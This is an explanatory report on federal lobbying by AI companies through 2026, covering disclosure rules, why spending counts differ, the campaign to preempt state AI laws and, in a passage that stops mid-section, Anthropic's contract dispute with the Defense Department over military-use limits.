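# Federal Lobbying by AI Companies in 2026

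## How federal lobbying is reported and counted

US disclosure law defines federal lobbying as paid contact with members of Congress, their staff or senior executive branch officials to influence policy, together with the work of preparing for that contact. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had no federal lobbyists four years ago, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. In 2026 both reported their largest lobbying budgets so far. They and older technology companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied on AI safety rules, AI chip exports, the military's use of AI models, and the data centers and electricity that the models need.

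Each of the two labs reports a few million dollars of lobbying a year, a small fraction of the federal total. All federal lobbying passed $5 billion in 2025, according to *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026), a Bloomberg Government survey of the lobbying industry. The figures are hard to interpret because people add up the same public forms in different ways. A headline about record AI lobbying may be based on one company's form, on a set of companies that an advocacy group picked, or on the income of lobbying firms, and these totals can differ by tens of millions of dollars.

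### Who must register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007, requires lobbyists and their employers to register and to file quarterly reports. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate set out the working rules in their joint *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), last revised in February 2025. The guidance does not have the force of law. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the act itself.

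A person is a lobbyist for a client if the client pays for the work, the person makes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the person's time working for that client over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a call, letter or email to a covered official, or a meeting with one, on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, cabinet secretaries and the ranks just below them, political appointees in confidential or policy posts, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered, so an AI company can discuss policy with them without making a lobbying contact.

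Another exemption, important for companies with military customers, covers technical conversations that an existing contract requires. Attempts to win the next contract or to change the policy behind the current one still count as lobbying contacts.

A person counts as a lobbyist only if they meet both the contact test and the time test. In an example from the guidance, one lawyer at a firm spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and meets officials, while a colleague spends 25 percent and meets none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much the client pays.

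Registration also depends on the amount of money involved. A lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organization with in-house lobbyists (its own employees) must register once its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 a quarter. Both have 45 days to register. The thresholds are adjusted for inflation and will next change on January 1, 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*. A frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, can easily exceed $16,000. Anthropic spent about a hundred times that in the first quarter of 2026. The thresholds matter more for small start-ups, which can do some lobbying without appearing in the records.

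### What a quarterly filing contains

Registered organizations file reports within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The 2026 deadlines were January 20, April 20, July 20 and October 20, so news stories about lobbying money cluster around those dates.

The dollar amount on the form is a good-faith estimate. Filers tick a box for amounts below $5,000 and round larger amounts to the nearest $10,000, so a firm with $5,700 of income from a client reports $10,000. Rounding hardly affects totals of a million dollars or more, but the method of estimating has a larger effect. The guidance allows one company to ask its staff to track the share of their time that goes to lobbying, and another to report the whole budget of its Washington office plus whatever it spent elsewhere.

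Anthropic's form for January to March 2026 is typical. Anthropic (2026) reported expenses of $1,560,000 and named seven in-house lobbyists, three of them new, including a former White House liaison to the Senate. It ticked the House, the Senate and the White House Office as the bodies it had contacted. The subjects it listed included export controls, energy infrastructure, children's online safety and the Defense Department's acceptable use policy for AI, along with several bills by number.

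The form does not list spending by subject. It also omits the dates of meetings, the names of the officials who attended, what was said, and the filer's position on each subject. A reader can learn that Anthropic lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, but not whether the company wanted it passed or whether that work cost $5,000 or $500,000. Counting how often a subject appears is no substitute for spending figures, since Anthropic pasted largely the same text under each of the three issue areas it reported (computer industry, science and technology, and defense).

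The single total is less informative for a bigger company. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June covers nineteen issue areas, including online advertising, immigration, the opioid crisis and international tax, and its total combines Google's lobbying on all of them. Nearly everything on Anthropic's form concerns AI, so its total is a fair measure of the company's lobbying on AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a sample of the forms each year. For the latest audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO sampled 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports and asked the filers for supporting paperwork. Filers could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports, and the reported amount differed from the paperwork by $10,000 or more in only about 2 percent of those. But an estimated 22 percent of reports may have left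 out a lobbyist's earlier government job.

That is some reassurance about the dollar figures, but GAO does not look for people who failed to register or check whether filers disclosed all of their lobbying. Enforcement is also light. Violations carry civil fines of up to $200,000 and criminal sentences of up to five years in prison, but the US Attorney's Office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025. The totals are good evidence of what registered companies reported as lobbying, but much weaker evidence of how much they did to influence the government.

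### Accounting methods, and what stays outside the total

Each organization with in-house lobbyists also chooses one of three ways to calculate its expenses:

- Method A uses the LDA's own definitions. Anthropic uses this one.
- Method B is for charities, which may reuse the lobbying figure they already calculate for the tax authorities.
- Method C is for businesses and trade associations, and rests on the tax code's rules for lobbying costs.

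Method A leaves out lobbying of state and local officials, as well as "grassroots" lobbying (campaigns that urge the public to contact lawmakers). The tax definitions cover fewer executive officials but include both of these kinds of lobbying, and a filer that chooses them may not subtract either. A company that fought AI bills in a dozen state capitals could therefore report a much larger "federal" total under Method C than under Method A, even with the same amount of lobbying in Washington. Filers must keep the tax-based methods for a whole calendar year, so if a company's total jumps or drops between December and January, it is worth checking first whether the company changed methods.

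Under Method A, the lobbying total excludes most public campaigns. In the guidance's example, a corporation plans a campaign for a new road and buys advertisements telling residents to contact their representatives. The corporation must count the cost of producing the plan but not the cost of the advertising space. Money for think tanks is generally excluded too, because research counts only if, at the time of the work, it is intended for use in lobbying contacts. Election spending is also separate and can be far larger. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group backing candidates who favor AI safety rules. That was almost thirteen times Anthropic's lobbying total for that quarter.

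Fees for advice can also go unreported. TurbineOne, a defense AI company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging, but the firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives this example and concludes that the full flow of money is impossible to quantify.

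A registered company must include in its total the time that policy staff spend on lobbying, even if they fall below the 20 percent line and are not named on the form. If the chief executive flies to Washington once a quarter to see a covered official, the total must also include the plane ticket, a share of the executive's salary, and the time of the assistant who wrote the talking points.

Google may be able to avoid reporting the cost of lobbying by its own executives. *Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reported that Google employs its lobbyists through a subsidiary, which keeps that cost off the disclosure form. Lobbying lawyers told the group that a handful of other companies have similar subsidiaries, generally to make expenses easier to calculate.

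### Counting the same dollar twice

Many companies employ their own lobbyists and also hire lobbying firms. A company must include what it pays those firms in the lobbying total it reports. Each firm also files a separate report on the client that lists the same payments as income, so the public database contains them twice.

Anthropic reported $1.56 million in lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2026. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, found that it paid outside firms $490,000 in the same months. If Anthropic followed the guidance, its total already includes those fees, so adding the two figures to get $2.05 million overstates its spending by almost a third. Subtracting the fees from the total leaves about $1.07 million for Anthropic's own staff, overhead and any trade-group dues. An outsider cannot confirm that the fees were included,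 because the form has no separate line for them.

Excluding all the lobbying firms' reports would undercount spending, because a start-up with no lobbyist of its own files nothing, and its spending appears only as income in the reports of the firms it hires. According to Oprysko, more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026. A careful count uses the company's own filing where one exists and the firms' reports where it does not.

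Amended reports can also cause double counting, though the error is smaller. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and then amended the figure to $920,000. Legilist, a website that republishes the filings, lists both versions, so adding every line for the year gives $4.04 million instead of the actual total of $3.13 million.

### Why two counts of one company differ

The Axios news story *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Issue One's analysis are both widely available, but they give different figures for Google and Microsoft for April to June 2026.

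| Company | Axios | Issue One |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Meta | $5.99 million | nearly $6 million |
| Google / Alphabet | $3.57 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | about $3 million |

Double counting is unlikely to have caused the discrepancies. If Issue One had added outside firms' reports to the companies' own, its figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would be too high as well, but those figures agree.

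The two figures may differ because Axios counted Google, while Issue One counted Alphabet, the parent company that owns Google and other businesses. Under the LDA, the legal entity that employs the lobbyist generally has to file, and the act does not expressly provide for combined filings by a corporate group. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, files for itself. Legilist shows that Waymo reported $930,000 for the first quarter of 2026, from the same floor of the same Washington building as Google. For the second quarter, Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026) put Waymo's federal lobbying at more than $1 million. Google's own form for that quarter lists nineteen issue areas, and transportation is not among them.

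Waymo accounts for more than half of the $1.73 million gap between the two Google figures. The rest, up to about $700,000, probably belongs to other Alphabet units that file separately, but this is a guess because Issue One does not list the subsidiaries it included. The Microsoft gap of roughly $300,000 is unexplained. A subsidiary with its own registration could explain it, but neither Axios nor Issue One names one. Both Google figures are usable, but comparing $3.57 million in one quarter with $5.3 million in another would mistake a difference in counting for growth.

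### The kinds of total, and what "record" means in each

The simplest total is the amount in a single company's own filing. A "record" quarter is the company's highest since it began reporting. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) used "record" in this sense for both companies' first quarter of 2026, and Quartz (2026) did the same for their second, when they spent a combined $3.17 million. Both have short lobbying histories. Anthropic started lobbying in March 2024, so its second-quarter record beat at most nine earlier quarters. Meta spent three times as much in the same quarter.

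A basket adds up the spending reported in the filings of a chosen list of organizations. Issue One counted $41.8 million for 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations from January to June 2026, 10 percent more than the same list spent a year earlier. (A subheading on the analysis wrongly gives the period as April to June.) The first version of Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) put the total at $41 million because the American joint venture that runs TikTok had missed the July deadline. Its late report added $740,000.

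Trade associations reintroduce some double counting, because a member company must include the lobbying share of its dues in its own total. The effect is small here. TechNet and NetChoice, the two associations that Issue One itemizes, spent a combined $500,000 in the second quarter, so they can add at most that much overlap.

Fortune (2026) reported that 11 top technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and that such companies were spending more than ever. That may well be right, but whether a group's total is a record depends on which companies it includes. If some are labs that had no lobbyists four years ago, the total will tend to rise even if the older companies spend the same as before.

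The largest numbers come from Bloomberg Government, a news and data service that measures lobbying firms' income from AI-related work. Its analysts search the firms' reports for keywords and add up the fees. They leave out the companies' own filings, and therefore all in-house lobbying. When a report mentions AI along with five other subjects, they count the whole fee, because firms do not have to split it by subject. The keywords are also broad, including "robotics", "smart glasses" and "internet of things". The tally therefore understates total AI lobbying but overstates what firms earned from AI alone. It can also differ widely from a company's official total. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms $772,000 for AI-related work, by Oprysko's figures, and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall.

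Bloomberg Government tallies what lobbying firms took in from reports with AI keywords, using data that begin in 2019. It found a record $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025 and counted almost $130 million for the whole year. Its next analysis, by Oprysko, put the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, 36 percent above the same quarter a year before. These figures are inconsistent, because a 36 percent rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in early 2025, and $37.2 million at the end of that year would then not have been a record. The analysts must have changed their method or revised their data between the two articles. The 36 percent is probably sound as a comparison within one analysis, but the apparent rise from $37 million to $53 million in a single quarter is not reliable.

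## 2023 to 2025: the first AI lobbyists and the campaign to override state AI laws

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a federal lobbyist. Older organizations that already had lobbyists took up AI first. Nearly 140 filers mentioned AI in their lobbying reports for the first quarter of 2023, according to Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023). They included Meta, Google and Amazon, as well as the Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association. In June 2023, OpenAI was still planning to hire its first chief congressional lobbyist.

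### The first registrations

Anthropic began lobbying the federal government before OpenAI did, on January 23, 2023, when registrations by two outside firms, Aquia Group and Tower 19, took effect. Sources usually give the start as March 2024, when Anthropic registered a lobbyist of its own. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on March 19 and named one person, Rachel Appleton, a former Senate Judiciary Committee counsel. Legis1, a website that tracks lobbying, gives March 2023. It may have used the date of the outside firms' paperwork, which was due by March 9, 45 days after their registrations took effect.

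Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* dates OpenAI's first federal lobbyist hires to November 2023, probably because of a similar lag. OpenAI's own registration took effect on October 3. The law firm DLA Piper had started working for it a day earlier, according to Oprysko (2023) in *OpenAI registers to lobby*. OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist, Chan Park, had been Microsoft's senior director of congressional affairs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on 'Hard' Regulation Task* confirms that the company had not lobbied Congress before that quarter.

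OpenAI then hired lobbyists with ties to both parties. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023), effective that November, lists a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, and a former aide to the Republican speaker Paul Ryan. Six days after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, OpenAI added Miller Strategies, whose team included Vice President Mike Pence's former director of legislative affairs. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) also lists energy as an issue area, which Akin Gump's had not. Anthropic made a similar hire in November 2025. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) names six lobbyists for Anthropic, including a special assistant to Trump in his first term, and covers export controls, power transmission and AI safety.

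Meta and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI models run on, were already lobbying the federal government before 2023. Meta has had federal lobbyists since 2009. Nvidia's disclosures go back to 2015, according to Legis1, but it was a minor presence until it hired the firm Tiber Creek in October 2022. It registered its own lobbyists effective March 31, 2025.

### What the four companies spent

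The 2025 totals below for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI come from Issue One, and Anthropic's total is the sum of its own reports. The 2024 figures for Meta and OpenAI are estimates calculated from the growth rates Issue One gives.

| Company | First federal lobbyists | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2009 | about $24.3 million | $26.29 million |
| Nvidia | 2015 or earlier | $640,000 | $4.95 million |
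| Anthropic | January 2023 | about $720,000 | $3.13 million |
| OpenAI | October 2023 | about $1.76 million | $2.99 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent under $300,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, puts OpenAI's spending from 2023 to 2025 at $5.01 million. Subtracting 2024 and 2025 leaves about $260,000 for 2023, when OpenAI lobbied for only three months. Sources differ on Anthropic's 2023 spending. Oprysko (2024), in *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist*, reported that Anthropic paid its two lobbying firms $280,000, while Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000. Tower 19, one of the two firms, registered its client as Aquia Group, on behalf of Anthropic. If Aquia paid Tower 19 out of its own fee, the higher figure counts that money twice.

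Anthropic appears to have spent $720,000 on in-house lobbying in 2024. Legis1 counted $3.92 million, apparently up to September 2025, but it seems to have included both the original and the amended report for that year's second quarter, which adds $910,000. Subtracting that and the $2.29 million Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2025 leaves $720,000.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose almost eightfold in a year, mainly because of its fight over chip exports to China. Some of the increase may come from Nvidia starting to file its own reports, which also cover staff time and overhead.

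Growth was uneven within 2025. Anthropic and Nvidia both reached $1 million in a quarter for the first time between July and September, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* reports that the three smaller spenders all cut back in the last quarter, Nvidia from $1.9 million to $1.4 million, OpenAI from $920,000 to $890,000, and Anthropic from $1 million to $840,000. The Washington Examiner's figure for Anthropic that quarter is $1.1 million because it includes outside firms' fees.

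Meta spent $6.5 million in the same three months, more than twice what OpenAI spent all year. In 2025 it had 89 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress, and spent more on lobbying than in any previous year. Like Google's, its total includes lobbying on subjects other than AI, such as children's online safety, privacy and digital taxes.

Some large technology companies spent less on lobbying. Issue One counted $71 million in spending by eight companies, with Microsoft's total down 2 percent to $10.1 million and that of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, down about 20 percent from a record in 2024. Other counts for the same year are higher. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites more than $105 million for 11 companies, and *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives a total of $109 million.

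### One lobbyist in four

Lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million in AI-related income in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's analysis. They have earned almost $420 million since 2019, including nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. That leaves around $120 million from 2019 through 2022, before ChatGPT's effect on Washington, which is less than they earned in 2025 alone.

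Some of that money came from organizations that don't build AI. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI developers to respect its members' copyrights, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, more than tripled its payments to outside firms, to $1 million.

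In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, searched the House's lobbying database for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists, or 26 percent, had reported such work at least once in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2022. The number of organizations lobbying on these subjects rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same period. The Chamber of Commerce used the most lobbyists, 91.

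The count includes anyone who mentioned AI at least once, so a lobbyist who listed it in a single report, next to taxes and highway funding, counts as much as one who works on nothing else. That a quarter of lobbyists mentioned AI therefore does not mean that a quarter of all lobbying was about AI. The search also misses some people, such as those who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centers.

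Public Citizen's new report, which counts each lobbyist once, shows that the number of AI lobbyists rose from 2,210 in 2023 to 3,570 in 2025, or 62 percent. The number of lobbyist-client pairs rose from 3,555 to 6,110, or 72 percent. Public Citizen's 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, announced more than 3,400 AI lobbyists for 2023, but that figure counted pairs, so a person with five clients appeared five times. Comparing it with the 3,570 for 2025 would greatly understate the growth. The 2024 report also did not search for data centers, but adding them made little difference to the 2023 figures, which had been 2,136 people and 3,410 pairs.

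### The ten-year moratorium

In 2024 most of these lobbyists wanted Washington to do very little. They mainly argued that fears of AI were overblown and that the United States need not copy the European Union's new AI Act, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Congress passed no broad AI law, and states began to write their own. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI measures in 2025, according to a count Moore cites, and California and New York enacted transparency requirements for large AI companies. The industry now needed Congress to override state laws.

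The campaign's goal was preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption was a dominant lobbying subject of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). House Republicans used that year's tax-and-spending bill to propose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. To satisfy that rule, the Senate version of the moratorium was written so that states that kept regulating AI stood to lose federal broadband funding. Minkin, in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an Issue One analysis, describes this as a choice between regulatory authority and crucial funds.

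On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. It failed because Senate Republicans objected to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Minkin also credits civil society groups.

Minkin links the moratorium to record lobbying by large technology companies, eight of which spent $36 million in the first half of 2025. The individual companies' figures only weakly support that link. Compared with the first half of 2024, Meta's spending rose by 1.5 percent, Microsoft's by 2 percent and Alphabet's by 7 percent. Nvidia's rose by 388 percent, but its main concern was chips. Companies with dozens of lobbyists can assign them to a new subject without spending more, so even an intense campaign would barely change the totals.

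### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in the fall. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee and had championed the moratorium, promised it would return. House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, which attracts proposals that could not pass alone because Congress passes it nearly every year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, urged Congress on December 3, 2025, to oppose state regulation of AI, according to the Revolving Door Project. But the leaders did not have the votes, and the defense bill went forward that month without preemption.

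On December 11 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force and challenge state laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and the law stays in force until a court agrees. Issue One counted the order among the technology industry's biggest wins of the year and called it a moratorium on AI regulation, which overstates its effect. A later president can also withdraw the order, and Bloomberg Government noted that only an act of Congress would bind future administrations.

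The order still had some value to the companies. It put the federal government on their side in court, and state legislators drafting new AI bills had to consider a possible lawsuit.

### Who wanted one national rule

The administration and the major AI companies favored a federal standard, but they did not all want the same one. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic objected to removing state laws before a federal standard existed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium that June and asked for a national transparency standard that would require labs to publish how they test their models for serious risks. In September, Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety law.

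The lobbying forms hardly show this split. NOTUS's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, lists "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" as the specific issues in one area. Total spending on AI lobbying is not a measure of the money behind preemption, because it includes Anthropic's $3.13 million and the record labels' fees, which belong on the other side.

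OpenAI also lobbied state officials, which is not federal lobbying. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, accuses the company of working to weaken California's law and a stricter 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists. Calvin also says OpenAI got New York's law weakened by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's. He is an opponent of OpenAI, which subpoenaed him over his work on the California law, so his account calls for some caution.

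The case for a single national rule is mostly about the cost of complying with different state laws. A developer usually offers the same model in every state. If one state requires a safety report before release, another defines "high risk" differently and a third lets users sue, the developer must satisfy all three or withhold the product somewhere. Large companies can pay lawyers to handle these differences, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to. The strictest large state can also in effect set the rule for the whole country, though nobody outside it voted for its legislators. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, worked on 808 bills in 2025 across the states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico.

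These numbers probably exaggerate the burden, because most bills never become law and companies don't have to comply with them unless they do. TechNet says its position prevailed 87 percent of the time, which suggests that few of the measures it disliked passed. If Calvin is right that New York's law ended up close to California's, the two most important laws for frontier labs were also becoming more alike without action by Congress. The cost argument is stronger for companies that use AI in hiring, lending or health care, where states regulate many different things.

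The main argument against preemption is that the ten-year moratorium would have suspended state laws without providing federal protections to replace them. Congress had failed to regulate AI "in any meaningful way", as Tanglis and O'Grady put it, and once the state laws were gone the industry would have had little reason to want a federal one. J.B. Branch, also of Public Citizen, proposed a federal baseline that states could exceed, which is how many consumer and environmental laws already work. That would provide federal protections, but states that went further would still create the differences the companies complained about.

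### The proposals of 2026

By April 2026 the administration had a policy blueprint for regulating AI, and OpenAI was hiring lobbyists and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). Super PACs that favored a national standard were raising money for the midterm elections.

The most developed attempt in Congress came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would preempt state laws on the development of AI for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), whereas the 2025 provision had covered state AI laws in general for ten. A requirement to test a new model before release concerns development,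 while a ban on using AI to reject job applicants concerns use. Many laws would fall somewhere between the two.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered something in return for blocking state laws. It would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

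That was not enough for many who had opposed the moratorium. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan is a House Democrat. An AI safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years is a long time in AI, even if it is short enough to look like a trial period. Critics also had reason to suspect that Congress, which had not yet passed a general AI law, would extend the freeze when it ran out.

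*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that by mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. OpenAI was meanwhile preparing for more state legislation. It hired Jessica Schumer, a former Amazon policy executive and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, to run its policy work in the Northeast, and a Republican from Meta to run it in the Southeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

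Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. Those laws remained in force unless a court blocked them, and a legal fight over Colorado's was under way. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the Democrats' midterm victory, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

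## January to March 2026: Anthropic outspends OpenAI amid disputes over military use and chip exports

Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). OpenAI spent $1.02 million, up from $560,000. Anthropic had narrowly outspent OpenAI in 2025, but in this quarter it spent about 50 percent more. Axios reports growth of 344 percent for Anthropic and 78.6 percent for OpenAI, based on rounded amounts. The unrounded amounts give 333 and 82 percent.

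The table combines figures from Munis and from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The 2025 amounts for Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia are estimates calculated from the reported changes.

| Company | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $8.0 million | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet | about $3.7 million | $4.13 million |
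| ByteDance | $2.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $1.56 million |
| Nvidia | about $950,000 | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $560,000 | $1.02 million |

Issue One counted $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 companies and their trade associations, only slightly more than the same group had spent a year earlier. Meta and ByteDance together cut their spending by about $2.1 million, which offset most of the increases elsewhere. ByteDance had less to lobby about after January, when it completed the deal that kept TikTok legal in the United States.

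Nvidia's spending rose 37 percent from the first quarter of 2025 by Issue One's count, yet Axios describes it as steady. The two are compatible because that quarter was low compared with Nvidia's 2025 average of about $1.24 million a quarter.

Issue One also counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. Roughly half worked for two older companies, Alphabet (88) and Meta (86). Thirty of the lobbyists worked for lobbying firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

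### First-time clients

Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the quarter, up 36 percent, according to Bloomberg Government. More than 100 of the clients were newcomers, including start-ups, universities, nonprofits and advocacy groups. Many had no particular bill in mind, Oprysko reported. Some companies wanted government contracts and paid lobbyists to pitch procurement officials while the administration was pushing agencies to adopt AI tools quickly.

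Coretsu, a little-known start-up that offers AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000. Only Microsoft paid outside firms more for AI-related work, and OpenAI paid them $330,000. Most newcomers whose fees Oprysko gives spent far less. Lucid Bots, a drone maker, paid $30,000 for about a month of work, and Character AI, whose users design AI characters to talk to, paid $40,000. Existing clients probably supplied most of the roughly $14 million increase, since a hundred newcomers paying $40,000 each would account for about $4 million of it.

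Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm that represents Amazon and Waymo, told Oprysko that many companies mainly want to avoid being caught off guard by new rules, and that not lobbying is the expensive choice. Hoefer has an obvious interest in clients believing this. But by then the government was taking actions that could badly hurt an individual AI company, most clearly Anthropic.

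For more than a year, lobbyists had concentrated on the White House. After the administration released its framework for AI legislation in March, they began turning to the lawmakers who could enact or block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over the terms of a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of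 what followed.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

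In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions. He also argued that AI makes surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law did not satisfy him because such surveillance might be legal.

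The department's main argument was that vendors should not decide how the military uses AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on January 9, 2026, that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The argument has some merit, because Congress and the courts set limits on the military, and a commander who has built a system around a model cannot easily stop to negotiate with its supplier. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

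Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If the company refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He made a formal supply chain determination on March 3, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

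### Two courts, two answers

A supply chain designation lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts if its products could expose the military to spying or sabotage. Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts on March 9 because the Defense Department had relied on two statutes.

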